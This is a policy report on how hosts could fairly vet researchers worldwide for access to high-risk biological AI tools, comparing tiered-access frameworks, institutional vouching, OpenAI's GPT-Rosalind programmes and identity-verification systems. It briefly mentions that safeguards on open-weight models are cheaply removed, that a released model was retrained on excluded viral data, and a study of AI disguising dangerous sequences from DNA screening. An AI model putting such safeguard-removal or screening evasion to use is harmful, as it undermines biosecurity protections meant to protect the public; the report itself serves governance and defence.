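# Vetting researchers fairly across countries for access to sensitive biological AI

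## What a secure biological AI environment is and what vetting must establish

A secure environment, or enclave, is a controlled computing system in which approved users can run a tool or analyse data but cannot take either away. Health researchers already use such systems to study patient records, which could cause harm if they leaked. Some biosecurity experts now want to put a small class of AI tools for biology in similar environments, so that researchers with a legitimate need could use the tools but not copy them. Vetting is the set of checks a host makes on a person, an institution and a purpose before it grants access. It is hardest when applicants come from countries that issue different credentials, organise laboratory safety differently and keep different criminal records.

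### Biological AI tools and the concern about a few of them

A biological AI tool is an AI system trained or adapted to predict, analyse or design biological molecules, genomes or experiments. AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins. ESM3 and Evo 2 learn patterns from large collections of protein and genome sequences, roughly as a chatbot learns patterns from text. A general language model can do similar work once its developer sets it up for laboratory use. Steph Guerra, a biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at the US research institute RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) that she hopes such systems will speed up the search for cures for diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's.

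Some biological AI tools raise concern because knowledge about a pathogen can be used for both defence and attack. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, give the example of tools that guide vaccine development by predicting how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. A malicious user could use the same predictions to develop a more harmful variant. Most tools raise no such concern. Carter and Butchello place a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules at the lowest risk level, and a model such as one trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and checked against new laboratory data at the highest.

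It is unclear how much a high-risk model would help an attacker. Scientists have used AI models to design new viruses, though these infect bacteria and not people. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Guerra calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway, since an attacker would still have to obtain materials and then make, test and release an agent. She adds that nobody can easily test the risk across the whole pathway. The case for restricting a few tools is therefore precautionary and rests on the size of the possible harm more than on any measured increase in its likelihood.

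### Weights and hosted access

A developer can let other people use a model in two ways. It can share the model weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has them can run the model without supervision. Or it can keep the weights and offer hosted access, where the user sends a request through an interface, the host's computers run the model, and the user receives only the answer.

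Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer control what users do with them. Users can retrain the model, remove its safeguards and pass copies to others. Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models, which anyone may download, and found that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The problem extends to specialised biology tools such as Evo 2. Its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms from the training data, and the model did badly on human viruses as a result. A later team trained the released model further on some of the missing material and improved its predictions. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report both results in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*; some of them belonged to that later team.

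A host that keeps a model's weights can also keep its safeguards in place, log requests, notice unusual numbers or patterns of queries, and close accounts. Hosted access may also reach more people. Published weights are of little use to a laboratory without powerful computers or staff who can install the software, and Carter and Butchello argue for this reason that hosting is an important means of achieving equitable access. However, reviewers and rival teams sometimes need the full model to reproduce a result or build on it. Some developers therefore offer both. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through an interface, but gives the weights only to users who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. This is an example of managed access, which means letting only users who meet stated criteria use a tool, with stricter criteria for riskier tools.

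### From application to supervised use

In ordinary hosted access, a user sends queries to a model and receives its answers. In a secure environment, researchers can also bring their own code and run long analyses, but all the work stays on the host's systems. Bloomfield and colleagues describe how this would work for the pathogen data used to train AI. They draw on health research, where OpenSAFELY in England and a US enclave for COVID-19 records already operate this way. The same design would suit the AI tools themselves.

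A researcher applies with a named institution and project, and signs an agreement that limits use to that project and prohibits dangerous aims. The host checks the application and may require training in biosecurity. Bloomfield and colleagues would scale these checks to the hazard, requiring confirmed identity for moderately sensitive data, approval of the particular use at the next level, and advance screening of the person for the most dangerous material. An approved user logs in with more than a password to an isolated machine that accepts no incoming internet traffic. The host controls which software the user can install and records who did what. Monitoring software flags unusual behaviour, such as a sudden surge in activity or a login from an unexpected country. The location check would need careful tuning in a system with users all over the world.

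Results leave the environment only after a check. In health research, a person often reads them for anything that could identify a patient. Bloomfield and colleagues would extend that check to dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions, and would bar users from exporting the weights of any model trained on the most hazardous data. These controls are expensive, and existing examples do not include large AI training runs, so the design is partly untested for this use. Supervision limits what a wrongly admitted user could do, but the host still has to choose whom to admit.

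### Who controls the tools now

As of December 2026, no international secure environment for high-risk biological AI tools appears to be running. The nearest thing is the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform planned by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccine development. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, describe it as a global capability for researchers, public health officials and vaccine manufacturers, with stricter verification for riskier functions. (Carter, who also co-wrote the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework, advises CEPI on biosecurity.) Technical development is only beginning. In March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa held a workshop in Nairobi, where participants asked that decisions about trusted users take account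 of context and that representative bodies oversee those decisions.

Other proposals are less international. Jaime Yassif wrote in February 2026 that the Nuclear Threat Initiative would work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice. Bloomfield and colleagues ask the US Congress to fund a shared environment for American laboratories, and say the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. More than 100 researchers have backed governing certain biological data as strictly as health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), but support for limits on data does not settle who would run an international facility.

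Companies and national bodies control most of the restricted tools. The US company OpenAI, for example, offers a family of life-science models named GPT-Rosalind. Since September 2026 it has made them available worldwide to organisations it judges eligible (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, 2026). An organisation must apply, pass verification and describe its intended use. Buying a subscription does not give access (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

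GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released on 30 October, shows how much can depend on vetting. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), it has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, the company's main model. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. The company says that GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests to make biological weapons. For sensitive questions that fall short of such requests, OpenAI relies on knowing who the user is.

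OpenAI also chooses the members of a separate biodefence programme. Its early partners include Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government facility, and CEPI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*. CEPI, which plans the nearest thing to an international environment, therefore obtains one of its models on a company's terms. Britain has taken a national route. The government's announcement of its AI Biosecurity Lab, which appears in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, describes an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, including trusted access to their models. The lab's stated mission is to strengthen Britain's own biosecurity, although a minister called it "a major new global institution", according to Engadget's *The UK is investing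 $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab*.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, argues that most of the latest model development happens in academic labs, where promotion committees reward openly released code and weights and seldom give credit for a managed release. Nobody vets the users of openly released tools, so a secure environment can only govern tools whose developers choose or are required to put them there.

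### The four questions

A host needs to know whether each applicant is who they say they are, belongs to a real scientific organisation and has a legitimate purpose, and whether there is a known reason to refuse them.

A good answer to one vetting question does not make up for a bad answer to another. Someone who has stolen a professor's password can point to a real university and a sensible project while lying about who they are. The founder of a shell company may give her real name. A virologist with a long record may propose work that no responsible institution would approve. Someone with a real name, a real employer and a sound project may still be on a sanctions list. A background check looks for such reasons to refuse a person by searching criminal, security or sanctions records.

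The conditions in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* nearly match the questions about identity, affiliation and purpose. Applicants need a verifiable identity, a link to an organisation, authority to apply on its behalf, and a research purpose that fits its mission. OpenAI relies partly on the customer to identify reasons to refuse an individual. The customer attests to its own controls against insider threats, with background checks "where appropriate". The reliability of that attestation depends on which records the customer can search, and these differ between countries.

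The four answers give the host some confidence, but they don't show what a person intends. Carter and Butchello concede that decisions about legitimacy will ultimately depend on the "good-faith judgments" of the people who make them.

### Two errors

A host can err by turning away a researcher with a legitimate purpose (a false refusal) or by admitting someone who intends harm or will misuse the access (a false admission).

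False refusals are easy to overlook because the host rarely learns what the refused researcher would have produced. During an outbreak, the loss could be a vaccine candidate or an early warning. Delay can have a similar effect. Bloomfield and colleagues note that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, that some scientists find the decisions arbitrary, and that applicants have little chance to appeal. A false admission may do no damage, or it may contribute to a catastrophe.

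Given the same evidence, a stricter host wrongly admits fewer people but wrongly refuses more. Only better evidence can reduce both errors together. As a made-up example, suppose 10,000 people apply, one of them means harm, and a strict requirement excludes a tenth of the honest applicants. The host then refuses about 1,000 honest people to stop at most one dangerous person. This could still be justified if that person could do enough damage.

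### Three applicants and two rules

Three hypothetical applicants show where evidence is limited. Applicant A is a postdoctoral researcher at a large US university with an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews the safety of the university's biological work. Applicant B is a virologist at a national public health laboratory in a country that does not require such committees, and applies from a personal email address. Applicant C is a bioinformatician (a scientist who studies biology using computers) at a two-year-old company in a middle-income country, and has few publications. The host does not initially know whether any of them intends harm.

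The host could treat applicants from different countries alike by applying either of two rules. A same-documents rule requires every applicant to submit the same listed documents. A same-assurance rule requires every applicant to give the host the same degree of confidence, using any evidence that can provide it. If every country had the same institutions, a given document would be about equally strong evidence everywhere, and the two rules would usually lead to the same decisions.

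Suppose the host asks for a message from an institutional email address and a letter from a biosafety committee. A sends both the same afternoon. B can send neither, so a host that follows the same-documents rule refuses B, even though a national laboratory is much harder to fake than a letterhead. The letter is meant to show that someone responsible at the institution knows about the project and oversees its safety, so a host that follows the same-assurance rule looks for other evidence of this. It might find the laboratory's number on the health ministry's website, telephone the director, and ask for a signed account of who supervises B's work. That could leave the host as confident about B as about A, or it could uncover a problem. The same-documents rule can also be too lenient, since a committee that never meets can send the same letter as one that reads every proposal.

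Requiring the same documents from every applicant is cheap to administer, lets applicants see in advance what they need, and gives refused applicants a list to cite on appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules for sensitive data that leave "little room for local, subjective decisions", so that similar cases are treated alike. Their argument applies with some force to vetting people, since an official who may accept any evidence may also favour familiar applicants. Yet Carter and Butchello warn that common measures of legitimacy already favour well-resourced, established institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South, and several of the experts they interviewed asked for flexible criteria. CEPI hopes to combine clear, objective criteria set in advance with decisions that depend on context. One way to do this would be to set the required level of confidence in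 advance and publish, for each of the four questions, a list of the evidence that can supply it.

Such a list would help B, whose evidence exists in a form that the host did not expect. It would help C less. A telephone call can confirm that C's company exists and that C works there, but neither C nor the company has had time to build a record.

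## How current schemes vet biology users and whom they leave out

The closest thing to a published list of acceptable evidence is the one Carter and Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative in January 2026 to guide developers of biological AI tools. The list is voluntary, and they expect developers to adapt it.

### Four risk levels and the checks at each

Carter and Butchello sort tools by how much their abilities would help someone cause harm. They place the protein-interaction model at level 1 (very low) and the model trained on high-risk pathogens at level 4 (high). A large general model trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequence is at level 2 (low) if nobody has confirmed its predictions in a laboratory. Their example for level 3 (medium) is a model that redesigns adeno-associated virus, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells, so that it escapes a patient's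 existing immunity. This model is unlikely to work on other viruses.

A tool may move up a level if its developers trained it on new experimental data, if it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. Carter and Butchello admit that there is no established method for assigning levels and that many developers lack the expertise for a full risk assessment. Two developers could therefore place similar tools at different levels and ask their users for different proof.

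Level 1 has no checks, and each later level adds to those before it. At level 2, the host automatically checks an email address or telephone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI tools. An institutional email address, membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation of the affiliation can show that link. If the host doesn't know the institution, it can look for a website or other public information.

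At level 3, the host verifies the user's identity more thoroughly, by telephone, video call or a government document. It also confirms that the user belongs to the scientific community. Evidence can include publications, conference appearances, an ORCID record (a permanent ID linking researchers to their work) or public information that the user's company does relevant work. Someone with none of these may still give a reasonable explanation. The user also takes a course on preventing misuse, if one exists.

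At level 4, the user needs a specific project that requires the tool. The host checks funding documents and looks for signs that the institution supports or oversees the work. It can also contact someone else at the institution who knows about the plans.

These checks apply to people who will receive the full model. Carter and Butchello relax them by one level for hosted access, where the host can still supervise use. Anyone may use a level 2 tool through an interface, while a level 3 tool requires only the level 2 checks and a level 4 tool only the level 3 checks.

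A secure environment fits neither case exactly, since its users never receive the weights but can do more than send queries. Carter and Butchello mention protected systems that prevent downloading as an extra precaution when a developer provides the full model at levels 3 and 4, which suggests that the stricter checks would apply. But a host could argue that it is offering hosted access and apply the looser checks. For the most dangerous tools, this choice determines whether an applicant must document a project or only give a reason, which matters most to people without grants.

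Even the level 4 checks are lighter than those DNA synthesis companies often apply when an order resembles a pathogen, which may include a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello justify the difference by noting that an AI tool supplies no physical material, but they say tools connected to laboratory robots may need more oversight.

Most of the checks are lists of options, so the framework comes closer to requiring the same level of assurance about every user than to requiring the same documents. But it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. One host might accept a phone call and a reasonable explanation while another insists on publications, and both could claim to follow the guidance.

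Carter and Butchello based the guidance on interviews, first with six developers and funders who had tried or considered managed access, then with 15 more people about a draft of the framework. They discussed a full version at an online workshop in September 2025. This was a sensible way to find practical obstacles. One small foundation had never needed formal checks on the people using its datasets because it mostly worked with people it already knew. A small international organisation expected to spend staff time on every user it verified. But Carter and Butchello did not test the checks on real applicants, so nobody knows how many honest people the checks would turn away or whether they would stop a dishonest one.

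Carter and Butchello's warning that measures of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions also applies to their own list, because institutional email addresses, publications and grants are all easier to get at a wealthy university. One interviewee wanted a person to assess the evidence, rather than leaving the final decision to an automated check. Human review takes staff, and Carter and Butchello concede that a developer with little money or high staff turnover may struggle to keep up even the level 2 checks. They suggest shared platforms partly for this reason. Another interviewee said that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because they fear that their research interests could bring funding cuts or intimidation.

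### Institutions that vouch for their researchers

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose moving much of the vetting from the host to the applicant's employer. They base the scheme on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to identify their customers and refuse those under sanctions. A researcher would apply through their own institution, which would confirm their identity, role and purpose and check that they are not on a government exclusion list. The host would keep a list of institutions it trusts and accept their word. It would then monitor what users do with the tool, and could cut off an institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused it.

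The case for this arrangement is that an employer has hired, trained and supervised the researcher, and so knows things that a distant host can't easily find out. Feldman and colleagues also argue that software cannot reliably tell whether a newly designed protein is dangerous, so it is more practical to ask whether its designer is trustworthy.

Feldman and colleagues define research institutions broadly, to include universities, government laboratories, non-profit institutes, hospital research centres and the research divisions of companies. Each host would set its own standard for trusting an institution and raise it for riskier tools. It might look for signs such as a biosafety committee, US federal funding that comes with oversight rules, a record of compliance, and an existing relationship with the host. For a model that can design whole genomes, Feldman and colleagues expect the standard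 to limit access in effect to institutions that have shown they can oversee such work.

They claim that hosts could introduce the scheme immediately, using existing institutional infrastructure and no new legislation. This is plausible for an American host that serves large American universities. Applicant A's university already screens foreign partners, manages federal grants and runs a biosafety committee, but it would still have to make someone responsible for vouching for applicants. A committee set up to review experiments doesn't necessarily know how to judge a request for software, and the university would have to accept some of the blame if the person it vouched for caused harm.

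The main precedent that Feldman and colleagues use, the US Federal Select Agent Program, gives the government a role that the voluntary scheme lacks. The program controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories decide which of their staff may handle the material, but federal law also requires them to register and appoint responsible officials, and the Department of Justice carries out security risk assessments on individuals. A voluntary scheme could copy the laboratories' role straight away, but the government would have to take part for it to copy the rest. Feldman and colleagues do discuss federal vetting for the riskiest tools, and say that it would be the most difficult option because it needs its own funding, infrastructure and staff.

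The claim is weaker still for a host with users worldwide. One criterion refers to American funding. Counting a compliance record and an existing relationship favours institutions that already have access, so a laboratory that has never been on a trusted list is less likely to join one. The host would also have to judge universities, ministries and companies in countries it knows little about. Feldman and colleagues leave the specific criteria for trusting an institution to each host because hosts face different threats and have different resources and users. That is reasonable, but an international host would need help choosing those criteria.

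Someone without a trusted employer could use a sponsor, an institution that vouches for a user and answers for that user's conduct. Feldman and colleagues intend this for visiting scholars, collaborators and independent researchers. The sponsor would submit the request, vet the person and the proposed use, and oversee the work afterwards. Any misuse would damage the sponsor's standing with hosts, so sponsors would have good reason to be careful. They would also have a reason to refuse honest strangers, since they carry the risk and may gain little from the research.

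Feldman and colleagues also suggest that a host could treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That seems a mistake. A university might refuse because nobody there has met the applicant, because its lawyers worry about liability, or because the responsible office is busy. A scientist who trained abroad and kept in touch with former colleagues would find a sponsor more easily than an equally honest one who never left their home country, so the host would be treating a lack of contacts as evidence of danger.

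They also leave review times and appeals to each host. Appeals would matter a great deal because Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share their exclusion lists. Sharing stops a person who misused one platform from moving to another, but it would also spread any mistake. If one host wrongly accused a researcher, that person could lose access to every tool, with no agreed way to correct the record.

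The scheme also has security limits. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that a government could set up a front institution to vouch for its own people, and that a real employee could misuse a tool slowly enough to escape notice. Feldman and colleagues think vouching would work best against people acting alone.

### OpenAI's routes in late 2026

OpenAI approves organisations, which then choose and supervise the people who use its models. Under Trusted Access for Biology Research, approved organisations can use the company's mainline models for legitimate biological work. Access to GPT-Rosalind requires a separate application.

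OpenAI asks Trusted Access customers to declare that they have misconduct policies and ways to report wrongdoing, that they review who has access, and that a named person is responsible for insider threats and for overseeing use of the programme. Customers must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. The company can demand more documents at any time, and can suspend or end access "in its sole discretion" and without a refund. Customers also agree to cover the cost of third-party claims if someone breaks the terms, although government bodies that cannot legally agree to this are exempt. A large drug company would probably find these terms routine, but a start-up might need a lawyer to read them.

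When OpenAI launched the GPT-Rosalind family in April 2026, only qualified business customers in the United States could access it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. By June the company had begun to extend access abroad, according to Tech Times' *GPT-Rosalind Drug Discovery Update* (2026). The worldwide release followed in September.

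OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form from the trial period, gives an idea of what the company looks for. An organisation had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, and have a compliance process, controls against insider misuse and a designated person accountable for safety. It also had to give access only to people with an approved need and withdraw it promptly when that need ended. The person who submitted the form then went through a government ID check and gave basic information about the business.

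The conditions for GPT-Rosalind-6, the newest model, are similar. Infobae reports that an organisation must show a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use, sound governance and control over access. Non-governmental organisations also go through business verification and compliance checks. Government bodies have a separate route, which covers only approved work in biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence. All customers must have a qualified person review the model's results before using them in experiments, publications or important decisions.

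OpenAI places approved organisations in one of two tiers, Discovery or Research. It describes Discovery as being for everyday scientific work, such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. Discovery uses the older GPT-Rosalind-5.5 model. Research is for frontier work and includes the newest model, which OpenAI's help page lists as GPT-6 Rosalind Research. OpenAI decides from the application which tier an organisation qualifies for, and its help page has no separate checklist for Research. An organisation in Discovery needs a further review to move up to Research.

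It also monitors Discovery users more strictly than Research users. An international host could similarly offer a less capable tool with closer monitoring to applicants it is unsure about, instead of refusing them.

OpenAI announced the Rosalind Academic Plan on 15 October 2026 in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. The company limits the plan to laboratories at US universities, and the head of the laboratory or another designated leader must apply. Each approved laboratory gets up to 30 places in a ChatGPT Business workspace, free for up to 12 months, according to *OpenAI бесплатно предоставит биологам доступ к специализированной модели GPT-Rosalind* (2026). University laboratories elsewhere need an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI.

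The restriction is more noticeable beside OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, which gives academics free use of the general chatbot. Lecturers and postdoctoral researchers in any supported country can apply if they belong to an eligible institution and have published relevant research in the past three years. They set up the account through an institutional email address. OpenAI therefore has a way to check academics abroad, though it may not be strict enough for a biology model that refuses fewer sensitive requests. The American limit may also have more to do with cost or law than with security.

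OpenAI offers access more widely for defensive work. Its biodefence programme is open to qualified applicants globally, according to its announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. Academic teams, non-profits, government-affiliated groups and small or medium-sized companies can propose projects such as disease surveillance or vaccine development, and successful applicants use GPT-Rosalind free. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants to explain who is involved, what they will do, how they will share the results and how they will manage safety and access. The announcement also offers access to government agencies with public health and biodefence missions, but only to "select U.S. government and allied partners".

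Rejected applicants learn little about why. OpenAI says it receives too many biodefence proposals to give detailed feedback, though applicants may revise and resubmit. It tells GPT-Rosalind applicants with questions about a decision to follow the instructions in the decision notice or contact customer support. The company offers no outside review in either case. Without a reason, a refused laboratory can't tell whether the problem was its project, its security or a missing document, so it doesn't know what other evidence might help.

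### Google, Anthropic and the international bodies

Google DeepMind requires anyone requesting the AlphaFold 3 weights to have a non-commercial affiliation. Carter and Butchello note a similar arrangement for ESM3, whose developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the model through an interface and releases a smaller version openly for academic research. They say that companies often consider misuse when they set such terms. But whether users are commercial is a poor guide to how risky their access would be. Google DeepMind's rule would let a careless university laboratory download the weights but exclude a careful company.

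Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made a commitment to Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab is a single national institution, so the commitment gives researchers abroad no obvious way to apply.

CEPI has not yet built its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, so applicants cannot prepare for its checks. Carter and Butchello point out that a body like CEPI may have an advantage in vetting, because a platform for people who share a funder or a common purpose can use membership, collaboration or sponsorship as evidence. CEPI would know some laboratories because it had paid for their work, and it could ask them about others. A laboratory with no connection to that network would need another way to qualify for access.

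A smaller international arrangement is further along. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, which works on safeguards for the life sciences, have announced tiered access to the data and tools from a study in *Science*. The study tested whether AI tools could disguise dangerous sequences from the companies that screen DNA orders, so the material could teach someone to evade those checks. The arrangement is more like a controlled archive than a running AI service, but someone still has to decide which applicants may see the material.

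| Scheme | Who may apply | Main proof | Countries | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Butchello, hosted level 4 tool | Identifiable users with a reason to use it | Identity, affiliation and a link to the scientific community | Any | No appeal set out |
| Feldman and colleagues | Staff of trusted institutions, and outsiders with a sponsor | The institution's endorsement | Any in principle, but the precedents are American | Each host decides |
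| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority, purpose and declared internal controls | No national limit in the published conditions | No appeal set out |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement | Mission, use, governance and access control | Worldwide, if eligible | Follow the decision notice or contact support |
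| OpenAI, Rosalind Academic Plan | Heads of university laboratories | OpenAI's verification of the laboratory | United States only | Follow the decision notice or contact support |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense Program | Teams with defensive projects | A proposal covering the work, its safety and its security | Worldwide, if qualified | No detailed feedback, but applicants may resubmit |
| CEPI, Pandemic Preparedness Engine (planned) | Researchers, health officials and vaccine makers | Stricter verification for riskier functions | Intended to be global | Not yet settled |

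### Where the three applicants would stop

Applicant A, the postdoctoral researcher at a large American university, would pass nearly everywhere but could not always apply alone. Under Carter and Butchello's checks, A's email address, publications and supervisor would be enough even for a level 4 tool. Under the vouching scheme, A would have to wait for the university to set up an office that handles requests. At OpenAI, A's supervisor would have to apply for the academic plan. If the university already has an Enterprise agreement, A would go through its administrator or OpenAI's account team. OpenAI does not extend one approval to every group with the same university address, so another laboratory's approval would not cover A. These rules would delay A more than shut A out, although A's laboratory might qualify only for Discovery.

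Applicant B, the virologist at a national public health laboratory, could be turned away for lacking an institutional email address before anyone looked at B's work. This barrier already exists outside AI. Carter and Butchello note that GISAID, an international database of influenza and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address. A virologist with only a personal address could not register, however useful the data would be to a public health laboratory.

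Carter and Butchello's checks allow B to explain the affiliation, show government ID and take a video call. For a level 4 project, the laboratory's director could confirm the plans and say who supervises the work. B would therefore pass if a person handled the application, but would probably fail if software automatically rejected personal email addresses.

Under the vouching scheme, the laboratory, rather than B, would have trouble qualifying. Feldman and colleagues count government laboratories as research institutions, but B's has no biosafety committee and may have no American funding and no history with the host. If the host left it off the list, B would need a sponsor, perhaps a foreign university that had worked with the laboratory. The university would then be vouching for a scientist it knew less well than the laboratory's director did.

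OpenAI has a request route for government and public-health teams, which seems to suit B. But the company's biodefence announcement refers to allied partners, so B's chances may depend on relations between B's government and the United States. The biodefence programme is more promising because government-affiliated teams from any country can apply. B could not apply alone from a personal account, though. Someone with authority would have to apply on the laboratory's behalf, and the laboratory would have to describe how it controls access.

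Applicant C, the bioinformatician at a two-year-old company, would get further than B at first. The company has a website, and C probably has a work email address. For level 3 checks, the company's mission could make up for C's short list of publications. C would have trouble getting access to a level 4 tool if the host wanted proof of a specific project. C could supply a budget, a letter of support and a colleague to telephone, but all would come from the same small company, and a shell company could supply the same evidence. Funding from an independent investor or a public agency would be much stronger evidence.

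Under the vouching scheme, the company would be unlikely to get on the trusted list because it has no compliance record and probably no committee, so C would need a sponsor. If a university that had never heard of the company declined to sponsor C, a host that followed Feldman and colleagues' suggestion would count the refusal against C.

Google DeepMind would let C use AlphaFold 3 through the interface but would not give the company the weights. OpenAI's academic plan would also exclude C, but its ordinary route to GPT-Rosalind may suit C better, because the published conditions concern the organisation and do not include a list of publications. C would have to pass business verification and show that it could prevent misuse by its own staff, which is hard in a firm with a handful of employees, where the person who approves access may also be the main user. But C can appoint someone to take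 charge of safety and write a misconduct policy within weeks, while building a longer publication record would take years.

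## Checking identity and scientific credentials

A host can use an applicant's papers to check identity and affiliation, and as some evidence of purpose. The host would normally check who the person is, then where they work, then whether there are signs that they do the kind of science they describe. No single check works for everyone, but people who fail one often pass another that bears on the same question, so a host can substitute one for the other.

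### Government identity documents

The applicant photographs a passport or national identity card, and software or a staff member compares it with a live image of the applicant's face. A match shows that a state has recorded a person with this name, date of birth and face, but not what the person does for a living.

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global Progress in Identification*, but this figure is a poor guide to how many scientists would fail an identity check. Over half are children whose births nobody registered, and in most regions nearly all adults now have a document. Sub-Saharan Africa is the exception, with coverage of about 80% of adults, up from 72% in 2017. Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says* lists eight countries where fewer than 70% of people have one: the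 Republic of Congo, Guinea, Mozambique, Niger, Sierra Leone, Tanzania, Togo and Uganda. Even there, a virologist on a government payroll probably had to show some document to get the job.

Proving identity remotely is harder. The World Bank counts 2.9 billion people without a digital ID that works for online transactions. In surveyed countries that offer such an ID, about 32% of adults said they had one, ranging from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey. In some countries, men are much more likely than women to hold basic identity documents, with a gap of as much as 20 percentage points in Niger. A host that accepted only online IDs would turn away many people who have a valid paper card. Automated checks can also fail on a document the software has never seen, or on a name that has two spellings in the Latin alphabet. Refugees may have no valid passport.

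A live video call can fill most of these gaps. The applicant shows whatever official document they have, and the host asks the employer to confirm that it employs the person on the call. This gives less certainty about the legal name than a passport does, but more about the job.

### Institutional email addresses

To check an email address, a host sends a link for the applicant to open. If the address belongs to a university or ministry, opening the link shows that the applicant can use an account the organisation issued. It doesn't show what post the person holds, or whether they still hold it, because students and retired professors have accounts too and some organisations are slow to close old accounts.

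The check is common in the life sciences. Besides the virus database GISAID, Carter and Butchello mention Addgene, a non-profit that distributes DNA samples to laboratories, and the equipment supplier Thermo Fisher.

Some researchers in lower-income countries use personal email accounts because their employer's mail server is unreliable or doesn't exist. Good figures on how many do so are hard to find, so a host can't easily predict how many honest applicants it would exclude by requiring an institutional address. It could learn this from its own records if it wrote down the reason for each refusal.

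The check also ranks applicants B and C the wrong way round, passing C and failing B, who works for a much better established institution. An email address is only as reliable as the organisation that issued it, so the host has to check the organisation separately. Once it has done that, a telephone call to B's laboratory is better evidence than C's email.

### Logging in through a university

Many universities can confirm to outside services that someone works for them. The researcher chooses their university from a list on the service's website and logs in on the university's own page. The university then sends the service a signed message confirming that this person has an account. It can choose to include their name and whether they are staff or a student. The service never receives the password. National identity federations set the rules for these exchanges, and eduGAIN connects the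 federations to one another.

A university login is stronger evidence than an email address because the university confirms the person's affiliation at each login. InAcademia, a service built on eduGAIN, lets a website check whether someone is a student or a member of staff or faculty, and it is free for some non-profit services.

At the end of 2025, eduGAIN had 83 member federations and 6,202 organisations that could confirm their users (Kremers, Sidorova and colleagues, *Report on Trust and Identity Services, Enabling Communities and Incubator*, 2026). More than half of the world's countries therefore appear to have no federation of their own in the network. GÉANT, the European academic network organisation that operates eduGAIN, counts 14 African countries in the network, including newcomers Burkina Faso, Ghana, Malawi, Tanzania and Togo (*Five new African members join eduGAIN!*, 2025),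 which leaves about 40 without a member federation. It says a shared federation, eduID.africa, exists for institutions in countries that have not set up their own.

Tanzania, Togo and Uganda are in eduGAIN and on the list of countries with low identity-document coverage. A university login could therefore help researchers in these countries when an automated check rejects their identity documents.

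Even in a member country, researchers can log in only if their institution has joined. The network mainly serves universities and research institutes. Applicant C's company would probably have no reason to belong, and B's laboratory might not either, because it reports to a health ministry.

A host may learn very little about an applicant from a successful login. Some universities withhold names and email addresses, often for privacy reasons, and Kremers and colleagues call this one of the biggest barriers for services. About a third of the organisations in eduGAIN (2,125 of 6,202) support a scheme for passing basic details to research services. The host would have to ask the applicant or the university's IT office for any missing details.

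### Levels of identity assurance and researcher passports

A login also doesn't show how carefully the university checked the person before giving them an account. REFEDS, an international group of people who run academic federations, has a framework that universities can use to report this.

At the low level of identity checking, the person may only have stated a name and confirmed an email address. At the medium level, they might have sent a copy of a photo ID and then talked to staff by live video. The high level also requires the university to check that the document is genuine and to guard against the risk that it is lost, stolen or out of date. The host can see from a separate marker whether the university updates someone's status within a month or a day of their leaving.

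The framework lets a host ask for a standard of checking without asking for a particular document, which is close to a same-assurance rule. A university in Malawi and one in Germany could reach the medium level in different ways and send the same marker. However, many logins carry no marker. Kremers and colleagues report that eduGAIN's planned requirement for every member organisation to support a baseline level of assurance was "yet to be implemented" at the end of 2025. An international host would have to treat a missing marker as unknown, because treating it as a failure would exclude universities that check their staff carefully but have not adopted the framework.

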